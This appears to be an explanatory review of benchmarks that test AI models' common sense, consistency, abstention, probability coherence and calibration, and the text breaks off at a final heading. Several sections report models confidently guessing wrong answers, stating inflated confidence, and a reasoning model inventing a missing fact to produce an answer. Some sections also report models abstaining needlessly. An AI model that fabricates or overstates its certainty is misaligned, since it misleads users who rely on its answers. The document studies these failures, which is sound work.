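Extended thinking raised accuracy by about 3 points for both models that Tang tested with and without it. It appeared to help on questions about social intent and to hurt on some others, a pattern Tang calls an "overthinking paradox". For example, GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on physics questions, but that is only four answers out of 15, so the evidence for a paradox is thin.

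Average accuracy was 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese. Tang concludes that the failures don't depend on English phrasing. The similar averages make that likely, but a model may have missed different questions in each language, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher in Chinese.

A bigger weakness is that Tang has no human scores, so nobody has checked whether people find the questions trivial. Some of the answers are disputable. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The official answer is to call, but many people would look up the steps on a phone with mobile data. In another question, a boat owner might reasonably walk to the dock first to ask whether the boat is safe to sail. All the models got the same three of the 100 questions wrong on every attempt. Tang describes these as shared blind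 spots, but the models could also have failed them because most people would reject the official answers.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Average accuracy hides whether a model misses the same questions every time or different ones on each attempt. Researchers separate the two by counting successes over several attempts. If a model has the same chance p of answering any question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

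P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all right) = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and always misses the rest has the same accuracy, but it scores 80% on both measures. The wider the gap between the two measures, the more the model's success on a question varies from one attempt to the next.

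Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used both measures on 18 models. They wrote 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question, the seed, and three variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

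The exam's main measure is much stricter than scoring a single answer. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. The prompts in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

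The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on that measure, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Answering correctly 16 times in a row is a demanding standard, so a fall from about 97% to 85.8% is less alarming than it may sound. The table compares the actual results with those expected if errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt.

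| Model | One try | 16 in a row, if errors were independent | 16 in a row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | about 97% | about 61% | 85.8% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. Astra averages 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 errors per set of 16 answers, but only 7.6% of sets contain any errors. Those sets therefore average 0.35 / 0.076, or about 4.6, errors each. If errors were independent, sets with any errors would average about 1.2.

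An average of 4.6 errors could mean that Astra always misses one of the four variants, or that it occasionally misses several. All five top models scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts. If that measure requires a success on every variant, none of the five models missed any variant on all four attempts.

The difference matters when a model works unsupervised. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of completing a 23-step task is just under 50% (0.97²³). This assumes that the steps fail independently and that nobody catches an error along the way. The exam's results suggest that a model repeating one kind of step would do better than this for most kinds of step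 and much worse for a few.

### Mostly a test of eyesight

Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the exam's prompts (316 of 544) contained pictures. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

Only 16 prompts, in four families, are labelled "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning", which covers basic physics, gravity and whether objects still exist when out of sight. A model could fail all 16 and still pass 97% of the exam. Another eight prompts concern cause and effect. By comparison, 52 test whether a model can follow strict instructions, such as avoiding a particular word, and 32 test whether it can manipulate symbols by rule.

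The label may be too narrow, since Kelly and colleagues required every seed to be solvable with common sense or perception and no expert knowledge. Misreading the third letter of a neon sign, for example, doesn't show a lack of common sense as people usually use the term. The exam's overall score is good evidence of how reliably models handle simple tasks, especially with pictures, but very weak evidence of whether they understand everyday life.

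The claim that people find the questions easy also needs qualification. Faisal reports that four people tried the seeds and at least three answered each one correctly. Their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below the 96% to 98% of the best models, although the models also answered the variants. If the average covers only the seeds in the final exam, more than a third of those seeds got one wrong answer from the four people.

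These figures also don't show how often a person would get 16 answers in a row right. If errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so only 21% of the time, though people's errors, like the models', are presumably concentrated in certain questions. Without a human score on the strict measure, the exam can't show that people are more reliable than Astra.

### Missing common sense or failing to use it

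Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail simple tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. Tang favours the second explanation for failures on BrainBench. Tang thinks a model has learned that a car must be present to be washed or repaired, but fails to apply this when a short distance makes walking look like the obvious answer.

That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A direct test would ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether someone can repair a boat that isn't at the dock. If the model answered no and still told the owner to walk, it would have the fact but fail to use it. If it also got the separate question wrong, it would lack the fact.

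Repeated attempts give indirect evidence of whether a model has the ability to answer a question. A model that sometimes answers correctly usually has that ability, and the perfect pass@4 scores in Humanity's First Exam suggest that the best models do. However, a single success can be luck. A model that can't count the mugs and picks at random from three plausible numbers, one of them correct, will be right at least once in four attempts 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁴).

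Persistent errors are no easier to interpret. GPT-4o's 15 wrong answers out of 15 could mean that it didn't know the object must be there, or that the short distance misled it every time. In that category, extended thinking gave GPT-5.4 two more correct answers out of 15 and Claude Opus 4.6 one fewer, though more reasoning might be expected to help a model that merely overlooks a fact. In Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. This fits the idea that some mistakes on written questions are lapses, whereas a model that has misperceived an image can't easily correct the mistake by reasoning.

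One could also object that the distinction is too sharp. Part of common sense is noticing when an everyday fact matters. A person who knew that a boat must be present to be repaired, but regularly forgot to bring it, would not seem sensible.

A majority vote among repeated answers can correct occasional lapses, as it did for PaLM, but it makes persistent errors worse. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right only 24% of the time on the BrainBench questions it didn't always get right, so a vote would usually pick a wrong answer.

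### Choosing questions that models miss

All three tests are weighted towards questions that models get wrong. SimpleBench's questions were meant to challenge the models of the time. Tang based the BrainBench categories on earlier reports of failures, online collections of AI mistakes and some exploratory testing. Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about elementary errors, then wrote new seed questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure look absurd.

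Building a test from questions that models miss is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of everyday questions right and always misses the rest. Someone who searches through 100,000 questions could build a test from the 100 or so it misses, and the model would score zero. That score would be accurate for those questions but badly misrepresent the model's common sense.

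Choosing questions that models miss and people get right exaggerates the contrast between them. If people and models each missed 5% of everyday questions, but not the same ones, a test made only of such questions would make people look far superior, and the opposite selection would do the same for models. There is a hint of this in BrainBench, where models do best, at 95%, on questions about exponential growth, a subject on which human intuition is known to be poor. Tang suggests that models have seen many classic examples, such as lily pads that double in area every day.

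The selection also limits the evidence for lapses. Kelly and colleagues tested each seed 20 times, with four attempts by each of five models. If every model had a 2% chance of a random slip on each attempt, 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of ordinary questions would have been failed at least once and so qualified. Some families may therefore come from a random slip rather than anything special about the question, and models should get most of those right on later attempts.

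None of the five models used for this selection in May and June 2026 was among the top scorers in November. The exam contains questions that were difficult for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models, but GPT-6.2 Astra may have different weak points. Its score of 92.4% could therefore be higher than it would be on questions chosen for its own mistakes. The score could also be far lower than the model's reliability on the ordinary questions people ask, because the selection removed every seed that all five earlier models answered correctly each time.

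Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so that developers can't train models on them. It is also running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models still miss. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. If each version replaces questions that models now get right with ones they still get wrong, scores could stay level even as models make fewer mistakes in everyday use.

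## Everyday questions that have no certain answer

SimpleBench, BrainBench and Humanity's First Exam all mark an answer as right or wrong. Many everyday questions have no single right answer, and part of common sense is noticing this. Some questions are underspecified. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight, a sensible reply would ask for the weight. Others rest on a false premise that the reply should correct, such as "Why do plastic plants need less water in winter?" Still others have only a probable answer, such as whether traffic was worse than usual after a highway accident, and the reply should give a likelihood.

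### Recognising a question with no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, some answerable and some not, into a test with more than 35,000 items. The dog's prescription is the researchers' example. They count any response that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including one that asks for missing details or points out a false assumption. A small Llama model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that the researchers labelled by hand.

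Researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The models almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was hardly better at abstaining than the version with 8 billion.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested newer models on one set of each kind. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

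| Kind of question | Why it has no definite answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail wouldn't help | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Underspecified context | The description lacks a necessary fact | 62% | 68% | 62% |
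| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Stale | The answer changed after the model's training | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The samples were small. The percentages for subjective questions are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there may have been only 14 such questions, and a gap of 10 points between two models means little. The low scores on stale questions may also be misleading. The original test used questions whose answers changed between October and December 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those questions, a model trained on later text could know the new answers.

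The results for missing facts and false premises are harder to explain away. All three models answered about a third or more of the questions they should have challenged. On the missing-facts set, made up of math word problems, they never abstained from an answerable problem, so their only fault there was answering too many of the unanswerable ones.

A model can also abstain too often. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, because they found that models seldom abstained needlessly. But in Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a version of the test in a public collection, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, and only 54% of its abstentions were justified. In the sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) drew from AbstentionBench, 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so about 45%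 of random abstentions would have been justified.

The newest models show the same problem in a specialist subject. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions when the right answer was included and about 74% when it wasn't. That 11-point rise was the largest of the eight; the smallest was 1.5 points. Some abstentions on the original questions were probably reasonable, since a model may lack the relevant knowledge. But a high abstention rate evidently doesn't mean that a model has detected what is wrong with a question.

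### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models flagged missing information less often than the ordinary chat models they were built from, despite reasoning at length. The reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. In one mathematics problem, the reasoning model s1 invented the missing fact and used it to calculate an answer.

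Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim, but later tests had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions from six families of open models. The chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models question unsuitable instructions to a robot, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less when its reasoning effort was raised.

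Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave people six questions each from a pool of 24, about school mathematics or common sense, and asked them to label each question "answerable" or "not definitively answerable". The 83 people whose answers the researchers kept did better than every reasoning model. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw examples of both kinds of question first and only had to choose between two labels. The models had to say in their own words that a question could not be definitively answered, although their prompt warned them that information might be missing.

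The models' reasoning usually identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of its length, and then continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state it.

If so, the rewards used in training may be the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Under such rewards, abstaining never earns more than guessing, however low the model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about ordinary test scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the reward so that a model lost points for continuing to reason after it had established whether information was missing. Abstention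 improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

This kind of training does not necessarily make a model worse at hard problems. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a Qwen3 model solved 86.4% of a set of difficult mathematics problems within eight attempts before it was trained on questions with missing premises, and 86.9% afterward.

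### Probabilities that have to fit together

When a question has only a probable answer, researchers can still check a model's probabilities against each other. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory. The simplest rule concerns an event X and its opposite:

P(X) + P(not X) = 1

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a model that puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the chance that it isn't at 0.6. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is supported and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it isn't, spending $1.30 to receive exactly one dollar. Whatever the true probability is, the two errors add up to at least 0.3, so checking the sum can reveal a mistake without an answer key.

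A model can pass the test and still give inaccurate numbers. If it gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails, its answers are coherent because they add up to 100%, but both are wrong.

Li and colleagues ran this test on 480 pairs, each consisting of a statement and its negation. Most concerned whether one sentence follows from another, and the rest came from medical research. The sum of Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities for each pair differed from 1 by 0.122 on average, and the sum of its token probabilities differed by 0.293. In 196 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. For Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities instead of text, the difference was 0.064. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed almost perfectly.

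This test can't detect every kind of incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put more complicated combinations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They used 12 pairs of weather conditions and 12 pairs of political or social events, with questions such as how likely a random day in England is to be rainy, cold, both, or either. One rule they tested was

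P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

All four models broke such rules in much the same way people do. The larger model in each family deviated less, but neither of the larger models was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull their estimates towards 50%. In the theory they favour, a person estimates a probability θ from N imagined cases, after adding β cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. The average estimate is then

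(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this becomes 0.8θ + 0.1. The table applies it to made-up but coherent weather probabilities.

| Event | Coherent probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 50% | 50% |
| Cold but not rainy | 20% | 26% |
| Rainy or cold | 70% | 66% |
| Neither rainy nor cold | 30% | 34% |

The first two estimates should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 10 points. The last two still add up to 100%, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other. A model with this bias would therefore always pass a test of whether its estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the estimates, predicts broadly the same pattern.

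Current models also pass the simple checks more easily than the harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models invented records from which they had to infer something unstated. In one item, news sources with different track records report on whether a factory will close. Separate questions ask for the chance that it closes, the chance that one newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The right answers fit together as

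0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

where 0.258 is the chance that the newspaper is careful and 0.307 is the overall chance of closure.

The probabilities that models gave to a set of alternatives nearly always added up to about 1. On the harder test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than 2 percentage points on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed by the equivalent of about 9 points for a probability near 50%. Each model's less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate. The records were artificial, so they test reasoning about evidence more than knowledge of daily life, but Potash's method could show which of a model's everyday estimates to doubt.

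### How far people agree about common sense

An answer key for common sense assumes that sensible people would agree with it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested that assumption in 2024 with 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 short statements. They wanted to know whether what one person considers common sense is also common sense to others, according to *Commonsensicality*, from CSSLab, their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Each person said whether they agreed with 50 of the statements and whether they thought most other people would, so about 23 people rated each statement.

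Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) report in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that raters' agreement with everyday statements varied widely. For example, 89% agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, but only 12 of 21 agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". An answer key based on the majority would mark the other nine as lacking common sense. The key would also be unreliable, because if 57% of all people agree with the saying, most of a new group of 21 would disagree with it about one time in four.

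Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, in addition to the typos and faulty options found in tests like HellaSwag. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of common-sense tests in which new labels contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding disputed items. For one experiment, *Hey, guess what* (2026) kept only the everyday events for which people's ratings matched the intended label, typical or untypical. This gives a cleaner answer key but removes the cases in which a model ought to be unsure.

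Nguyen and colleagues instead scored 35 models in the same way as the human raters. Consensus is the share of statements on which a model's own view matches the majority's, and awareness is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's view. The overall score combines them:

score = √(consensus × awareness)

The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third of people. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for consensus because it disagreed with a saying about success, but gained credit for awareness because it correctly predicted that most people would agree.

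The half of the score that measures how well a model predicts other people's views deserves more weight than the half that measures whether it agrees with the majority. Correct predictions show useful knowledge of what people think, but disagreeing with a majority of 12 to 9 isn't a mistake. Most of the models Nguyen and colleagues name are several generations old.

They also tested whether models can predict how divided people are, treating a 90% probability of "yes", for example, as a prediction that 90% of people would say yes. They used these predictions to calculate how widely people would agree on each statement, then compared the results with the human ratings. The best correlation was 0.43, while the human ratings had an internal reliability of 0.60. The models therefore captured some of the differences between statements, but less than the human data would allow.

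### Calibration without one right answer

Calibration compares confidence with the share of answers that are right, so its meaning changes when people disagree about what is right. Suppose 60% of people agree with each of 100 statements, and a model answers "agree" every time. The table shows how well calibrated the model would be at two levels of confidence under two answer keys.

| Answer key | Answers marked right | Model states 100% | Model states 60% |
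|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's view | 100 | Perfectly calibrated | Underconfident by 40 points |
| The view of one random person per statement | About 60 | Overconfident by 40 points | Well calibrated |

Both keys are valid. The majority key measures confidence about what most people think, and the other measures confidence about what any one person thinks. A researcher who uses a majority key without saying so will penalise a model for acknowledging real disagreement.

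Using the share of people who agree avoids this, but it takes many raters. If 15 of 25 people agree, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, and with 100 people it is about 10. The share also isn't the same as the probability that something will happen. Nine out of ten people might say that an accident slows traffic, while each of them puts the chance at 70%. To measure that probability, researchers need records of what happened, like the life tables behind LifeEval, and few everyday questions have such records.

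In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models with people's estimates. They started from COPA questions about which of two effects is more likely to follow an event. After a drought, for example, the right answer is that the crops perished and the wrong one is that the water became contaminated. Both could happen, so Kamath and colleagues made each outcome a separate item, turning 105 questions into 210 items, including the one about the highway accident. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each outcome was, from 0 to 100. When new participants rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the originals.

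Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each item 30 times. They matched people well on outcomes that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave a rating near the middle. More reasoning effort, tested on 30 items, didn't significantly change the typical rating for any of them.

Kamath and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence. They may be right, but nobody knows how often crops perish in a drought like the one described, so the models' extreme ratings might sometimes be more accurate than people's. Zhu and Griffiths inferred the opposite tendency in older models, a bias towards 50%, so neither seems to hold for all models and questions.

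The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, even at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random. This is weaker evidence of a difference, because each set of 30 answers came from a single model, and one person asked 30 times would probably also vary less than 30 people. Combining the ratings of all eight models brought the spread closer to the human one, but it was still smaller.

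People never closely agreed that an outcome had a medium likelihood. An average rating of 50 therefore reflected a range of opinions, and a model that always answered 50 would match the average but not most people's ratings.

### Testing both abilities on the same questions

Suppose a model is asked what dose of a drug to give a dog. If the dog weighs 20 kilograms, the right dose is 100 milligrams, and an ordinary calibration test can compare the model's confidence in that answer with its accuracy. Without the weight, there is no right answer, and confidence in any dose should fall sharply. If the model still states 95% confidence, its stated confidence does not reflect its information about doses. Separate tests of calibration and common sense would miss this failure, because calibration tests normally include only answerable questions and common-sense tests record only which option the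 model chose.

Very few studies have made this comparison. Xiong et al. and Damani et al. measured stated confidence on common-sense tests, but every question had one official answer. AbstentionBench includes some common-sense questions without a definite answer, but it records whether a model abstains, not how confident it is. Kamath et al. collected likelihoods from models and people for the same everyday events, but didn't test whether the models could recognise questions they shouldn't answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) comes closer, because it had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 state their confidence on both answerable and unanswerable questions. But those questions involve images, so low confidence could reflect trouble reading the picture as well as doubt about the question.

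## How stated confidence serves people who use AI models

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it to give its confidence as a percentage. They see an answer, sometimes with a hedge, or occasionally "I don't know", and have to decide whether to check. If a mistake would waste an hour and checking takes six minutes, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. Stated confidence helps with that decision only if it matches accuracy and people interpret it correctly. Laboratory studies of prompted confidence try to measure the first condition, but few studies have tested both.

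### How often released models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The company gives the models no web search or other tools, and tells them in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

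Another model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the answer key gives 24.8. The grader marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the grader marks the question as not attempted. With p partly correct answers, i incorrect ones and a questions not attempted, the guessing rate is

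guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues call this the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained or gave a partial answer.

| Model, autumn 2026 | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
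| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These four figures come from Artificial Analysis. The one for Astra is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the one for Opus is from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the two for Gemini are from the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. "High" is the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so the different labels don't mean Google's model ran below full effort.

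All four figures come from version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores from this version with those from the first, because the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

### Why a low guessing rate can mislead

The guessing rate is different from the share of answers that are wrong. The test's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, lets readers work out both percentages for three models. The figures are rounded.

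| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions, although its guessing rate was 69%. It also gave more right answers than Opus or Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon has the best net score (54, against 48 for Opus and 46 for Fable), but that score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer did less than about half that much harm, Fable would have the best score. Someone might therefore prefer Fable if they can easily spot a bad answer, and Carbon if they can't.

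Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate but wasn't among the top three on net score. It must therefore have answered at most about 48% of the questions fully and correctly.

Models with very different guessing rates can be wrong about equally often when they answer. In the first version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong and about 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku's guessing rate was lower because it abstained far more often. A user who did get an answer from Haiku had no more reason to trust it than one from GPT-5.

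The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration either, because the test doesn't record how confident the model is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and its confidence in each answer is 90%. It sensibly answers all of them and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100%, because it declined none of the 10 questions it got wrong. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, whatever confidence it stated.

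Even so, the gap between 4% and 59% is a real difference in behaviour. Opus failed to answer about 1,040 of the 3,000 questions correctly, so its guessing rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Scores for general ability don't predict guessing well. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more facts but didn't consistently guess less. They also listed limits of the first version, including that all the questions were in English and that GPT-5 wrote them.

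The test is also less informative about hedged answers, which are common in conversation. Models are told to give only the answer. In one of the grader's examples, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the grader marks the question as not attempted. A user might find that reply more helpful than a plain "I don't know".

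### Confidence on expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, most of them at graduate level or beyond, in mathematics, science, the humanities and other subjects. Models gave each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, reports the results.

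| Model | Year of release | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50% |

The calibration error here is a root mean square:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (aₖ − cₖ)² )

As in the ECE, aₖ is the accuracy in bin k and cₖ is the mean confidence. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than an ECE calculated from the same bins. The figures imply that GPT-4o's average stated confidence was between about 77% and 92% on questions it almost always got wrong. If it had stated 0% every time, its calibration error would have been only 2.7%.

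These errors are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem, because the organisers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. On a test made up of the 100 it missed, the same model would have 0% accuracy, 90% confidence and a calibration error of 90 points.

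GPT-5 is a better test of overconfidence because it came out after the exam, so nobody chose the questions because it got them wrong. Its error of 50% is still very large, but questions that earlier models got wrong may be unusually likely to mislead later ones. Newer models may be better calibrated, although accuracy alone can't show this. Artificial Analysis runs a refined version with 1,000 questions and still asks for a confidence score, but the results it says it reports are for accuracy.

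Results on medical exams are less extreme. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, tested 48 models on 300 questions in the style of a specialist board exam. The best performers, including the 2024 models GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had Brier scores of about 0.15 to 0.20 and an AUROC of about 0.6. The models were generally overconfident.

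A model that was right 80% of the time could get a Brier score of 0.16 by always stating 80%, so a score in that range may be less good than it sounds. With an AUROC of 0.6, the stated confidence would do little to help a doctor decide which answers to check.

Results for one medical field may not apply to another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared ten models across eleven clinical specialties and found that reasoning models were often more accurate and better calibrated, but that their advantage varied considerably by specialty and question type.

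### When the right option is missing

Exam questions always have a right answer, but a patient's records may leave out something essential. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried to imitate such gaps with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They tested four models from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so the study does not cover the newest models, although it dates from August 2026.

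In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence hardly changed, going from 80.9% without a warning to 79.8% with the strongest one, and the other models' confidence fell by at most about four points. But the questions were complete, and accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5 got 82.8% right without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one. Since the warnings made the questions no harder, a well-calibrated model should not have become much less confident. The researchers, however, see the small change in confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

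In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as correct. The last column shows the share of all replies that were wrong and had high stated confidence, with a threshold of about 80%.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Abstained, right option removed | Wrong with high confidence, right option removed |
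|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence was a much better warning of mistakes. About 23% of its wrong choices came with high confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A doctor who saw only the chosen option would be better off with GPT-4o, but one who also saw the confidence might be better off with GPT-5. Still, GPT-5's high-confidence mistakes rose from 3.4% of replies on the original questions to 18.6%.

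The wording of the new option probably made the models abstain less often. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and vitamin C is missing from the list, the question still contains enough information to determine the answer, so "None of these" would describe the problem better. Unlike the study of Arctic science questions, the experiment also did not measure how often the models abstained when the right option was present.

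### What readers think a model knows

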